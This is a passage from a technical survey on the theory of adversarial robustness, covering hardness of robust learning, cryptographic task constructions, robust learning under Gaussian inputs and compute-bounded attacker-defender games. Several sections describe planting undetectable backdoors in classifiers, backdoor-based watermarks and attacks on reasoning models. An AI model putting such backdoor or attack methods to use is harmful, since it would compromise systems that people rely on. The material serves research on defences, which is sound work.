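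However, Counter-Attack also rejects unchanged inputs that are within distance r of an input with a different output. In a concentrated space where the classifier gives each of two labels to a non-negligible share of inputs, Counter-Attack would reject almost all inputs once r reached a few times √n in Hamming distance. It is therefore only useful for classifiers that are already fairly robust at distance r.

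Garg and colleagues left open whether computational hardness can protect a classifier on a natural task such as image recognition, and two later cryptographic constructions do not settle the question. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) uses digital signatures to give any classifier a hidden weakness that others cannot efficiently exploit, so the hardness only restricts the use of a flaw that someone added on purpose. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* modifies any classification task so that cryptography helps the attacker instead.

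## What efficient learners can and cannot achieve

A learner with limited computing time can fail to find a robust classifier even when one exists and the training data are enough to identify it. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed this among four possible reasons why every known learning algorithm produced vulnerable classifiers:

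- No robust classifier exists.
- Finding one takes too much training data.
- Finding one takes too much computation.
- Efficient algorithms exist, but nobody has discovered them yet.

They gave evidence against the second explanation and for the third. Their results and most later hardness results use the corrupted-instance definition, which requires a robust classifier to give every point near x the label of x.

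### Enough data, too much computation

Suppose that one of N candidate classifiers is perfectly robust: it gives the right label to every point within the attacker's budget of every input. A learner with unlimited time can test each candidate on m training examples and discard it if it mislabels any point within the budget of any example. A candidate with adversarial risk above η survives this test with probability at most (1 − η)^m. The probability that any such candidate survives is therefore at most N · e^(−ηm), which is δ or less when

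m ≥ ln(N/δ)/η.

If each candidate has a 10,000-bit description and η = δ = 0.01, about 694,000 examples are enough. But the learner may have to check 2^10,000 candidates to find one that the examples do not rule out.

This bound does not depend on the budget, so the same number of examples is enough for ordinary learning, where the budget is zero. Bubeck and colleagues also prove a version in which even the best candidate makes some errors, and another for infinite families of tasks. For example, if a neural network generates the inputs of each class from Gaussian noise, the number of examples needed is roughly proportional to the network's number of weights times its number of layers.

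The standard PAC ("probably approximately correct") model of learning makes no assumption about the input distribution. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that robust learning in this model needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning, whatever changes the attacker may make.

This compares worst cases, so robustness can still require more data on a particular distribution. In a 2018 example by Schmidt and colleagues, the two classes are Gaussian distributions in d dimensions whose centres are far apart. One training example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but learning one that also resists small changes to every coordinate takes on the order of √d examples. Ordinary learning is unusually easy here, and √d examples is still a modest number.

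### Statistical queries and a hidden subspace

Nobody can yet prove, without assumptions, that a task of this kind is hard for every efficient algorithm. Bubeck and colleagues therefore proved hardness for a restricted kind of learner, which can only make statistical queries and never sees individual examples. In each query, the learner specifies a function that maps an input and its label to a value between 0 and 1, and an oracle returns the function's average over the distribution to within τ. For example, when learning a spam filter, the learner could query the share of emails that are spam and contain the word "invoice".

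A learner can answer T such queries itself using roughly T/τ² ordinary training examples. Many standard methods, including logistic regression and stochastic gradient descent, use the data only to estimate averages, so they fit this model.

The hard task starts from two distributions on the real line that share many of their moments, which are the averages of x, x², x³ and so on. A small case shows the idea:

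- Distribution A takes the values −1 and 1 with probability 1/2 each.
- Distribution B takes the value 0 with probability 2/3, and −√3 and √3 with probability 1/6 each.

A and B both have mean 0, variance 1 and third moment 0, like a standard normal variable, yet any value of A is at least 0.73 from any value of B. Pairs of distributions with more values can match the first m moments of the normal distribution for any m, but the gap between the two distributions shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. Bubeck and colleagues also add a little Gaussian noise to the values, so that both distributions have smooth densities.

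The construction uses inputs with d coordinates and k secret directions, all perpendicular to one another. Along each secret direction, the input follows A if its label is 0 and B if its label is 1. Along every other direction, it is Gaussian. Anyone who knows the secret directions can classify robustly, because the small gaps along the k directions add up to a distance of order √(k/m) between the classes.

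A statistical query reveals almost nothing about the secret directions. Because the moments match, the average of a function is almost exactly what it would be for purely Gaussian inputs, unless the function is sensitive to those directions. Exponentially many candidate subspaces are nearly perpendicular to one another, and each query can test only a tiny fraction of them. The learner therefore needs exponentially many queries, even if the oracle's error is exponentially small.

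So far, the learner cannot find any useful classifier, robust or not. Bubeck and colleagues make ordinary learning easy by adding one coordinate, which is 0 for one class and a small number ρ for the other. An efficient learner can then find a linear classifier that uses this coordinate to predict the label. But an attacker who can move inputs by ρ can remove the difference between the classes in this coordinate, which leaves the learner with the original hard task. Robust learning can therefore be exponentially harder than ordinary learning for algorithms that use statistical queries.

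The result has two weaknesses. First, the robust classifier tolerates only changes of slightly less than √(log d), although the inputs have length about √d. With a million coordinates, the limit is roughly 4 and the input length roughly 1,000. Second, a problem that is hard for statistical-query algorithms may be easy for others. Bubeck and colleagues knew of exceptions in which an efficient algorithm solves a system of linear equations over a finite field, but they considered a similar shortcut unlikely for their task.

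### Hardness from cryptography

Hardness results based on cryptographic assumptions apply to every efficient learner and allow much larger changes to the input. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, by Bubeck and colleagues, uses a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a random one. One class consists of truly random strings and the other of the generator's outputs.

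A very robust classifier exists because outputs are rare. With seeds of 5,000 bits and strings of 10,000 bits, at most 2^5,000 of the 2^10,000 strings are outputs. The probability that a random string lies within 1,000 bit changes of an output is below 2^(−300). A classifier that checks whether an input is within 500 bit changes of an output therefore resists any attack that changes up to 500 bits. But this classifier takes far too long to run, since an efficient version would break the generator. To account for such tasks, the paper revises the first of the four explanations to "no efficiently computable robust classifier exists".

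The paper also constructs a task that has an efficient robust classifier that is hard to learn. It uses a generator with a trapdoor, a secret that makes outputs easy to recognise. The Blum–Blum–Shub generator works with a number N, the product of two large primes. It repeatedly takes square roots modulo N and outputs the last bit of each. Here each string also contains its seed, so someone who knows the two primes can recompute the rest of the string and compare. Telling the classes apart without the primes would break a standard assumption related to factoring. As before, a coordinate that reveals the label makes ordinary learning easy.

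The construction had a gap. If an attacker changes one bit of the seed, the recomputed string looks completely different. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, observed that trying to undo every set of changes is efficient only for a constant number of changes. In a string of 10,000 bits, there are about 170 billion ways to choose three positions and about 3 × 10³³ ways to choose ten. Encoding the strings with an error-correcting code solves the problem. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2019) acknowledge the gap and point to this repair in *Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints*, which combines the two 2018 papers.

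Degwekar and colleagues also give a simpler construction that needs only one-way functions, the weakest standard assumption in cryptography. It uses a pseudorandom function F, which has a secret key and returns one bit for each input. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can distinguish its values from coin flips. To generate an example with label b:

1. Draw a random string x.
2. Let c be F(x) if b is 0, and the opposite bit if b is 1.
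3. Encode x and c together with an error-correcting code, and put b in front of the result.

Someone who knows the key can ignore the first bit, decode the rest, and compare c with F(x). This classifier is efficient and tolerates changes to an eighth of all bits. A learner without the key can only use the first bit, which an attacker can flip.

Accuracy on unchanged inputs makes an efficiently learned classifier more vulnerable. After the attacker flips the first bit, the input looks like an example of the other class to anyone who can't predict F. So a classifier that labels 99% of unchanged inputs correctly will mislabel about 99% of inputs after this single change. An efficient learner can reduce its adversarial risk to 1/2 by always giving the same label, but it cannot do noticeably better.

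### Hard to learn, or hard to compute

A small change to the last task leaves it with no efficient robust classifier. Degwekar and colleagues replace F with a function that no efficient algorithm can predict better than chance, even with help that depends on the function. A random function has this property, so the result needs no cryptographic assumption, but the examples then cannot be generated efficiently. A construction from one-way functions makes efficient generation possible.

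Another of their tasks shows that a learner can fail even when it knows how the data arise, a possibility the examples above leave open. The task uses a random linear code, a set of m-bit strings that is closed under bitwise addition modulo 2. One class consists of the strings in the code, and the other of the same strings with every bit flipped. From enough examples, a learner can work out the code by solving linear equations. It can then classify unchanged inputs perfectly and generate new examples of both classes.

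If the problem of learning parity with noise is as hard as cryptographers believe, random noise in about 0.1√m of the bits defeats every efficiently learned classifier. Whoever sets up the code can keep a trapdoor that still allows efficient classification at this noise level, provided the code is not truly random but only looks random to efficient algorithms. A classifier with unlimited computation could tolerate far more noise, in about 0.1m of the bits. Robust learning can therefore be hard even for a learner that has learned the distribution of the data.

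### What a hard natural task would imply

All of these tasks are artificial, and Bubeck and colleagues say the most important open question for their thesis is whether such hardness also occurs for natural distributions. Degwekar and colleagues prove that if a task has an efficient robust classifier but no efficient learner can find one, then one-way functions exist. They call this a win-win result, because either an efficient learner can find a robust classifier or the task yields new cryptography.

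The proof applies the same efficient attack to random examples of each class, producing two distributions of attacked inputs. These distributions are very different statistically, because a robust classifier can tell them apart. But no efficient learner can, since it would then have a classifier that works under this attack. A known theorem turns any such pair of distributions into a one-way function if an efficient algorithm can sample from both.

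Degwekar and colleagues say they would be very surprised if a natural task such as image classification produced one-way functions, let alone public-key encryption, which follows under further conditions. They therefore offer the optimistic interpretation that natural tasks with a robust classifier also have an efficient learner that researchers have not yet found.

The theorem supports this only weakly. Most cryptographers already believe that one-way functions exist, so deriving them from a natural task would not be a contradiction. The theorem also assumes a strong form of hardness, in which one fixed attack reduces every efficiently learned classifier to guessing. Image classifiers may instead each require a different attack. Robust learning could be hard in this weaker sense without yielding any cryptography. Degwekar and colleagues acknowledge that their definition weakens the result.

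### When only bounded attackers fail

Computational limits on the learner and the attacker can both matter in the same task. Garg and colleagues take a task on which every efficient learner produces a vulnerable classifier and add signatures to the task's inputs, as in their main construction. They conclude that efficient learners still cannot produce a classifier that resists unbounded attackers on the new task, although a classifier exists that resists all polynomial-time attackers.

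In the task based on the pseudorandom function F, each input now also contains a signature on the original input and an encoded public key. A learner can output a classifier that rejects the input if the signature is invalid and otherwise returns the first bit. A polynomial-time attacker cannot flip the first bit without forging a signature, so this classifier is almost perfectly robust against such attackers. The classifier does not depend on the secret key of F, so an efficient learner can find it.

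An attacker with unlimited computing power can flip the first bit and forge a matching signature. With the 512-bit signatures of the earlier example, this changes at most 513 bits. No efficiently learned classifier can reliably detect the forgery, because the changed input looks like a genuine example of the other class. A classifier that rejected such forgeries would reject genuine inputs equally often, and those rejections count as errors.

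Garg and colleagues' definition of the starting task is too strong. It requires every efficient learner to have an adversarial risk of almost 1, but a learner that always outputs the same label has a risk of only 1/2 when both labels are equally likely. The conclusion holds with 1/2 in place of 1, and the risk is close to 1 for any efficiently learned classifier that is accurate on unchanged inputs.

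A learner with unlimited computation could do better by finding the key of F and using the classifier that decodes x and c. An efficient learner on this task can be robust against computationally bounded attackers but not against unbounded ones.

### Why ordinary learning algorithms lose robustness

For Gaussian inputs, efficient learners can find robust classifiers for a broad range of tasks. These results measure robustness by boundary volume, here the share of inputs within Euclidean distance r of a point that the classifier labels differently. They concern agnostic learning, in which the labels need not follow any rule and the learner has to match the error rate of the best classifier in some class, up to a small ε.

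Halfspaces are robust classifiers for Gaussian inputs, because at most about 0.8r of the probability lies within distance r of their flat boundary. The standard way to learn them is to fit a polynomial to the labels and output its sign, which takes time d^Õ(1/ε²) in d dimensions. (The notation Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors.)

This algorithm's output is not a halfspace and need not be robust. The algorithm uses polynomials of degree about 1/ε², which include the product of the first 1/ε² coordinates. With ε = 0.1, this is a product of 100 coordinates, and its sign changes whenever one of them crosses zero. A change of size 0.01 can flip the label of 55% of inputs, compared with 0.8% for a halfspace.

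Lange and Vasilyan (2025), in *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals*, solved this problem for halfspaces without increasing the running time beyond d^Õ(1/ε²). Their algorithm has three parts:

1. It fits a polynomial under extra constraints, which ensure that random noise rarely changes the prediction and that few inputs are isolated, meaning that noise changes their prediction most of the time.
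2. It converts the polynomial into labels by using four different thresholds in different parts of the space.
3. It flips the label of isolated points.

The third step removes small islands of one label inside a region of the other, because an attacker could use them even if their total probability were almost zero. The resulting classifier has an error rate within O(ε) of that of the best halfspace and a boundary volume of O(r + ε). The theorem covers Gaussian inputs and many other distributions with a single peak and light tails.

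The method does not extend even to two halfspaces. Suppose the label is 1 in a band much thinner than r between two parallel boundaries, and 0 elsewhere. Every point in the band is isolated, so the last step would change the label of the whole band to 0. If the band has probability well above ε, this raises the error rate too much.

### The self-consistency constraint

*Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, by Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, covers all robust classifiers under Gaussian inputs. It measures a classifier's robustness by its boundary profile, a number K ≥ 1 such that the boundary volume at every distance r is at most Kr. K is a constant for halfspaces and Euclidean balls, of order √(log m) for intersections of m halfspaces, at most of order m for arbitrary combinations of m halfspaces, and at most of order d^(1/4) for convex sets in d dimensions.

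The algorithm outputs a classifier with boundary volume O(Kr) whose error rate is within ε of the best classifier with boundary profile K. Its running time is

d^Õ(K²/ε² + K⁴r²/ε⁴).

A natural approach would be to fit a polynomial p to the labels while limiting how much p varies within distance r of a typical input. But finding the largest and smallest values of a polynomial within a ball is NP-hard in general. The algorithm instead fits a polynomial Q(x, a) with one extra coordinate a. It uses Q(x, 0) to make predictions and Q(x, −r) and Q(x, r) as bounds on the predictions nearby. The bounds are valid if Q satisfies the self-consistency constraint

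‖∇ₓQ(x, a)‖ ≤ ∂Q(x, a)/∂a.

This requires Q to grow at least as fast in a as it can change in any direction of x.

To see why this is enough, let y be a point within distance r of x. Along the straight line from (x, r) to (y, 0), the coordinate a falls by r while x moves by at most r. By the constraint, the fall in a lowers Q by at least as much as the movement in x can raise it, so Q(y, 0) is at most Q(x, r). The same argument from (x, −r) shows that Q(y, 0) is at least Q(x, −r).

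For example, suppose the true label is 1 when the first coordinate x₁ is positive. The function Φ((x₁ + a)/0.1) is a smoothed version of this rule, and it satisfies the constraint exactly, because x₁ and a affect it equally. For r = 0.05 and an input with x₁ = 0.2, the bounds are 0.93 and 0.99. If the classifier outputs 1 whenever Q(x, 0) is at least 0.5, no change of size 0.05 can alter its output on this input. For x₁ = 0, the bounds are 0.31 and 0.69, so the prediction might change. The algorithm looks for polynomials that approximate functions of this kind.

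The algorithm needs no information about how far the training examples are from the boundary. It minimises the average difference between Q(x, 0) and the labels, subject to the self-consistency constraint and a limit of O(Kr) on the average gap between Q(x, r) and Q(x, −r). This is a convex problem, which standard methods solve in time polynomial in the number of coefficients.

A random threshold between 0 and 1 then turns Q(x, 0) into labels. The probability that the threshold falls between the two bounds is at most the gap between them, so the average boundary volume is O(Kr). Since a single threshold might give low error but a large boundary volume, the algorithm uses three thresholds and divides the space among them with at most 24 parallel cuts. The cuts add at most about 19r to the boundary volume, so the constant in O(Kr) is not small. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol proposed the extra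 coordinate and the method for dividing the space.

Both terms in the running time come from the degree of the polynomial. No polynomial can jump from 0 to 1 at a boundary, so the proof smooths the target with Gaussian noise of size σ. This adds an error of about Kσ, so σ can be at most about ε/K. Representing the smoothed target then takes a degree of about 1/σ², or K²/ε². A polynomial can satisfy the self-consistency constraint only approximately. For the bounds to hold throughout a ball of radius r, the violations must be exponentially small in r²/σ², which requires a degree of about r²/σ⁴, or K⁴r²/ε⁴.

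The second term does not matter as long as Kr is at most about ε. The exponent is then K²/ε², up to logarithmic factors. This matches a lower bound for statistical-query learners, which need about d^(K²/ε²) time to do as well as the best classifier with boundary profile K, even if their own output does not have to be robust. In this range, requiring robustness therefore adds almost nothing to the learning time, at least compared with other statistical-query algorithms. For larger r, the exponent can rise to K²/ε⁴, and nobody has shown whether this increase is necessary.

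The running time is polynomial in d only if K and ε are constants, and even then the algorithm is impractical. For K = 1 and ε = 0.1, the exponent is about 100, ignoring constants and logarithms, so the algorithm would take on the order of 10²⁰⁰ steps on 100 coordinates.

### How large the radius can be

The guarantee is useful only if r is below about 1/K, because otherwise a boundary volume of Kr is no restriction. Some classifiers reach this limit. For example, if a classifier alternates between two labels in parallel stripes of width 0.1, K is about 20, and every input is within 0.05, or 1/K, of a different label.

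Concentration of measure also limits r for all other classifiers. If a classifier assigns each label to half of all Gaussian inputs, then by the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality its boundary volume is at least 2Φ(r) − 1, with equality for a halfspace through the centre. This bound is about 8% for r = 0.1, 68% for r = 1 and 98% for r = 2.33. No balanced classifier can therefore have a K below about 0.8 or be robust to changes much larger than one standard deviation, however much time the learner has.

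This limit does not apply to the hard tasks because their inputs are not concentrated. In the task with secret directions, no feasible set of statistical queries can distinguish the inputs from Gaussian ones, but a gap separates the two classes. In the cryptographic tasks, the gap is a constant fraction of the largest possible distance. A learner that knows its inputs are Gaussian does not face this kind of structure.

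### Without assumptions about the distribution

Learning all classifiers with a small boundary profile requires some assumption about the inputs. Suppose the inputs are the strings of a large error-correcting code, any two of which are far apart. Every way of labelling these strings is then robust, and a learner cannot infer the label of one string from the labels of the others. Since the code can contain exponentially many strings, the learner may need exponentially many examples. This is consistent with the earlier bound on the number of examples, because the number of candidate classifiers is now doubly exponential.

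Robustness may be easier to achieve if someone supplies an accurate classifier. Zampetakis, Mamali and colleagues (2026), in *Testable Sanitization via Boundary Geometry*, give the example of a bank that buys a loan-approval classifier from another company. Even if the classifier is accurate, it may contain a hidden backdoor, or applicants may find adversarial examples. Cryptographic backdoors can be undetectable, so the bank cannot rely on finding them.

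For Gaussian inputs, the bank could label fresh inputs with the purchased classifier and train a replacement on them using the algorithm from *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*. The replacement has boundary volume O(Kr) even if the original is full of backdoors, and it mostly agrees with the original if the original is close to some classifier with boundary profile K.

Testable sanitization needs no assumption about the distribution. The algorithm receives sample inputs and can query a classifier f, which supposedly has a small boundary volume at some distance R. It must either reject f or output a classifier that is close to f and has a small boundary volume. It must not reject f if f is as robust as promised.

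The disadvantage is that the new classifier is robust only to changes of about R/√d, according to *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*. With 10,000 coordinates, this distance is about 100 times smaller than R. Zampetakis and colleagues show that the loss is unavoidable up to logarithmic factors. The new classifier may also differ from f on a share of inputs comparable to the permitted boundary volume, unless the boundary of f is sufficiently regular.

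A factor of √d can arise when a classifier's predictions are averaged over random noise. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate moves a point by about σ√d, but averaging over it protects only against changes of about σ. If we know only that f is constant within distance R of most inputs, the noise has to stay within that distance, so σ can be at most about R/√d. For a halfspace and Gaussian inputs, much larger noise is harmless, because only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can change the label.

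## How large a computing advantage decides the outcome

In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Greg Gluch, Shafi Goldwasser and Anastasiia Struss study what happens when the attacker and defender both have finite computing power but one has more. Comparing polynomial-time attackers with unbounded ones does not cover this case. They set explicit limits on each side's computing power and prove that every learnable classification task favours the attacker or the defender once the favoured side's power is about the square of its opponents'. For tasks with many valid answers, this can fail when the advantage is slightly smaller.

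### Attackers and defenders of a stated size

Each party is a circuit, a fixed network of logic gates, and its size is the number of gates. Size corresponds to running time up to logarithmic factors. Because a circuit could store the answers to a single known task, the model draws the input distribution and the true labelling at random from a known family, and both parties learn about them only through labelled examples.

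The attacker sends a batch of inputs. The defender must answer every one and may also flag it as suspicious. A flag does not excuse a wrong answer, unlike a rejection in the game of Garg and colleagues. The definitions allow batches of any size, but the theorems below use a single input.

The attacker may submit any input, not just one close to a natural input, so concentration of measure plays no part. The constraint on the attacker is that the inputs must look natural to the defender. This leads to two definitions:

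- A transferable attack is one attacker that beats every defender up to a given size without seeing the defender's model. All these defenders often answer its inputs wrongly, and they flag them about as often as natural inputs.
- An adversarial defence publishes an accurate classifier and a flagging rule before the attacker moves, and keeps only the rule's random choices and training data private. For every attacker up to a given size, either the classifier's error rate on the attacker's inputs stays below some bound, or the rule flags them at a different rate from natural inputs.

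### The dichotomy for classification

Suppose that a circuit of size √S/(4 log S) can learn a task with two labels to an error rate of ε, where ε is below 4%. Then at least one of the following exists:

- a transferable attack of size O(S) that fools every defender of size up to √S/log S;
- an adversarial defence of size O(S), plus the cost of running the classifier, that withstands every attacker of size up to about three quarters of √S/log S.

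For ε = 1%, the attack makes all these defenders err on at least 10% of its inputs, while their flag rates change by less than one percentage point. The defence keeps the error rate below 25% unless the flag rate changes by at least 0.005 percentage points.

The logarithm matters at practical sizes. If S is 10¹⁸, √S is a billion, but the theorem only covers opponents with roughly 20 million gates.

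The theorem also treats each input length separately, so a task could favour the attacker at some lengths and the defender at others. It guarantees only that one of the two succeeds at half or more of the lengths, in a limiting sense. It does not provide a way to find the winning circuit.

### The zero-sum game

The proof sets up a game in which one player picks an attacker circuit and the other picks a defender circuit, each limited to size s. The defender's payoff is a weighted sum of the probability of a correct answer and the difference between the flag rates on attacked and natural inputs. By von Neumann's min-max theorem, the game has a value that each player can guarantee by choosing a circuit at random from a suitable distribution.

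The best mixture might contain exponentially many circuits, which would be too large to build. Richard Lipton and Neal Young showed in 1994 that a uniform mixture of k circuits is nearly as good, where k is proportional to the logarithm of the number of choices open to the opponent. There are about 2^(s log s) circuits of size s, so k is about s log s. A single circuit that contains all k of them and runs one at random has size about s², up to logarithmic factors, which gives the quadratic advantage.

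If the game's value is low, the attacker's mixture keeps both quantities low against every small defender, so the mixture is a transferable attack.

If the value is high, the defender's mixture, B, either answers an attacker's inputs well or detects them. The defender trains an ordinary classifier f, publishes it, and tosses a private coin to choose one of two flagging rules:

- flag the input if B finds it suspicious;
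- flag the input if B's label differs from f's.

If B detects an attack, the flag rate under the first rule changes. Otherwise, B labels most of the attacker's inputs correctly. If f often mislabels those inputs, B and f disagree more often than they do on natural inputs, and the second rule reveals the attack.

Unlike an attacker in the game, a real attacker sees f before choosing an input. But because small circuits can learn the task, an attacker in the game can train its own copy of f and respond to that. The proof needs the learnability assumption for this step.

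### From three outcomes to two

The dichotomy refines a theorem from *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) that allowed a third outcome, a watermark. To create a watermark, the owner of a classifier plants a backdoor in it and keeps a set of natural-looking test inputs. A copy of the classifier errs on these inputs, but a model trained from scratch with enough computation does not, so the owner can identify a copy by its errors.

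Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss observe that a watermark already provides a transferable attack, since small defenders err on the test inputs and cannot recognise them. This makes the third outcome unnecessary. But the simpler statement is weaker in one respect, because the transferable attack in the dichotomy only has to beat defenders of size about √S, while the one in the older theorem could beat defenders of its own size S.

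The new proof also improves the constants. The table compares the two theorems at two levels of attack strength. The figures for the dichotomy are for classifiers with 1% error.

| Theorem | Error rate the attack forces | Change in flag rate stays below | Error rate under the defence stays below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trichotomy | 21% | 58 points | 92% |
| Dichotomy | 21% | 2 points | 54% |
| Trichotomy | 10% | 80 points | 44% |
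| Dichotomy | 10% | 1 point | 25% |

The improvement for attacks is substantial. A defender could easily notice an attack that changed the flag rate by 58 points, so the older theorem hardly guaranteed a hidden attack. The defence guarantees in the first two rows are weak in both theorems, because guessing between two labels gives an error rate of 50%, and only the guarantees in the last two rows are better than that.

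Part of the gain for defences comes from counting very small changes in the flag rate as detection. In the last row, a change of 0.005 percentage points counts. If the rule flags 10% of natural inputs, noticing such a change reliably would take hundreds of millions of inputs. Requiring a change of a full percentage point in the older theorem raises its bound only from 44% to 45%.

Głuch and colleagues derive a rule of thumb that if a defence exists against an attacker with computing budget T, a budget of about T² is enough for the defender. They add that the failure of a procedure with this budget is evidence that the task has a transferable attack. That evidence is weak because the theorem does not identify the right procedure, so the defender may have tried the wrong one.

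### Tasks that favour one side

Public-key encryption lets anyone encrypt a message with a public key, but only the holder of the secret key can decrypt it. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss use this kind of encryption to build a task with a transferable attack. Each natural input contains a public key, a bit y and an encryption of y, and its label is y. A classifier that reads the visible bit makes no errors on these inputs.

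The true label of any input with this key is the encrypted bit, even if the visible bit differs. The attacker encrypts a random bit and uses an unrelated random bit as the visible one. No polynomial-size defender can predict the label noticeably better than chance or distinguish the input from a natural one. The attacker needs no computing advantage here, since one polynomial-size attack beats every polynomial-size defender.

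The same method works on any classification task. It adds an encrypted 0 to each natural input, and replacing that with an encrypted 1 reverses the true label. Like the signature construction of Garg and colleagues, this changes the task, so it shows that transferable attacks can exist for a modified image task, for example, but not that they exist for the original one.

Głuch and colleagues had used fully homomorphic encryption, a stronger tool that allows computation on encrypted data. In their example, a line through the centre of a circle divides points on the circle into two classes, and half of the examples are encrypted. The attacker estimates the line to within an error of ε and sends an encrypted point close to the estimated boundary. Defenders that can run for up to about 1/ε² steps still misplace the line slightly, and they cannot tell that the point is difficult. For ε = 1%, they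 get about 5% of the attacker's inputs wrong. The attacker needs only about 1/ε steps, so it can beat defenders that have more computing power than it does.

Some simple tasks favour the defender even against attackers with unlimited computing power. Suppose inputs are whole numbers, labelled 1 at or above an unknown threshold and 0 below it. After seeing enough examples, the defender knows that the threshold lies in a narrow gap between the largest example labelled 0 and the smallest labelled 1. The defender flags every input in this gap, which is the only place its classifier can err, so an attacker who causes many errors also causes many flags. With an error rate of 1% and a 1% chance that training goes wrong, natural inputs fall in the gap at most 3% of the time. An attacker who causes errors on 10% of inputs therefore raises the flag rate by at least 7 percentage points.

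Głuch and colleagues prove a similar result for every class of classifiers with bounded VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. They also show that every transferable attack yields two distributions that are far apart but that circuits of limited size cannot distinguish. Such an attack therefore requires some form of computational hardness, as in the win-win results for learners.

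### Tasks with many valid answers

In a generative task, an input can have many valid answers, as most questions to a chatbot do. The second flagging rule then fails, because B and the published model can give different valid answers. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss construct a generative task with neither a transferable attack nor an adversarial defence when the computing advantage is slightly less than quadratic.

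The task uses a long computation that parallel processing cannot speed up much. Each input has a level ℓ and contains the state of the computation after ℓ steps, with a short proof that the state is correct. A valid answer contains a state at least √ℓ steps further on, with its own proof, so an input at level 10,000 needs an answer at level 10,100 or higher. Encryption hides the contents of half the inputs. Level ℓ occurs naturally with probability 2^(−ℓ), so a model can answer almost every natural input from a few stored states.

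Suppose the defender spends S steps on training and publishes a fixed model. The attacker can then find a failure as follows:

1. Encrypt an input at a low level and run the model on it.
2. Decrypt the answer and check it.
3. If it is valid, use it as the next input and repeat.

Reaching level S would take about 2√S valid answers in a row, or about two million if S is a trillion. The model cannot go much further than its training did, so it must eventually fail. The attacker re-encrypts the input that caused the failure and submits it half the time, and otherwise submits an ordinary unencrypted input. The defender cannot see the level of an encrypted input, so its flag rate does not change noticeably. The model errs on about a quarter or more of these submissions.

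A defender that computes after seeing the input can avoid these errors. For an input at level ℓ, it starts from the state in the input and runs the computation for √ℓ more steps, under encryption if necessary. An attacker of size O(S) cannot produce inputs at levels far above S, so the defender needs only about √S steps.

This defender also rules out a transferable attack, because its size is about √S and an attacker of size O(S) cannot fool it. The exact exponent is somewhat above 1/2 and depends on how hard the computation is to parallelize. If a computation of τ steps requires circuits of depth at least τ^0.9, the exponent is 0.56.

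In this task, the defender's advantage comes from using more computation on each input, not from withholding the model. The paper describes the result as a separation between computing after the input arrives and publishing a fixed model, but the theorem only covers published models that use much less than √S computation per input. The defender could publish a program that runs the extra √ℓ steps itself, and this program would answer just as well. Testing it √S times would take the attacker about S steps.

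A second task limits data instead of running time. The level is now the number of distinct digital signatures that someone can prove they hold, and parties can obtain signatures only from examples. Every published model trained on K examples fails, even if it can run for any polynomial time. A defender who draws 4√K fresh examples after seeing the input succeeds against attackers with at most K/4 examples. The defender could instead hold back some signatures from training, because the defense depends on the published model not revealing everything the defender can use.

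### Assumptions and open cases

Both separations assume identity-based fully homomorphic encryption, in which any string can serve as a public key. Each encrypted example comes with a secret key for a different string, which lets the attacker decrypt the model's answers to its own test inputs. The other assumptions differ:

- The running-time task needs non-parallelizing languages, which are problems that parallel circuits cannot solve much faster than a step-by-step computation. It also needs incrementally verifiable computation, which updates a short proof of correctness after every step.
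- The data task needs unforgeable signatures and zk-SNARKs, which are short proofs that someone knows a secret, such as a set of signatures, without revealing it.

*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025), the first version of the paper, already included a separation based on the second set of assumptions. The 2026 version added the separation in running time.

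No such separation is possible for classification, because a defender who computes after seeing the input can be turned into an adversarial defence of about the same total size. The new defence publishes an ordinary classifier and flags inputs on which that classifier and the original defender disagree. It is still open whether a classification task can lack both a transferable attack and a defence when the advantage is less than quadratic. It is also open whether every learnable generative task has one or the other at a quadratic advantage, or at any polynomial advantage.

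### Evidence from reasoning models

The separation formalises an observation about language models. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports that letting two early reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, reason for longer made them more robust to a variety of attacks without any adversarial training. In many cases the share of successful attacks fell towards zero. Exceptions included attacks that made the model reason less or exploited an ambiguous policy.

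*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu and Xiang, 2025) found the same benefit in smaller open models, but it reversed when attackers could see the intermediate reasoning. The theorem does not explain this reversal, since the defence in the running-time task uses no secret information.

The theorem's defence also computes each answer without consulting the published model, so what the model learned in training plays no role. In experiments, however, training matters a great deal. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra computation helps more when attacked inputs resemble the training data, so models that are already robust gain the most. The theorem proves that computation after the input arrives can improve robustness, but these models probably benefit through a different mechanism.

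Results for image classifiers are less encouraging. In 2022, Francesco Croce and colleagues tested several defences that adapt to each input as it arrives. Against attacks designed for them, none improved on fixed defences, and all increased the computation needed to run the classifier.

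## How concentrated real image data are

The concentration theorems apply to distributions with a known form, such as coin flips and Gaussian vectors. Nobody knows the distribution of photographs, so researchers must estimate from samples how concentrated it is. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gave the first general method for doing this that is guaranteed to converge.

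The method takes an error rate ε and a budget b, and looks for the set with probability at least ε whose b-expansion has the smallest probability. A defender who could not avoid an error rate of ε would choose this set as the error region, because the probability of its expansion is the lowest adversarial risk that any classifier with at least this error rate can have. If that risk is close to 1, every such classifier is vulnerable. If it is close to ε, concentration does not rule out a classifier with almost no vulnerability beyond its ordinary errors.

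### Searching among simple sets

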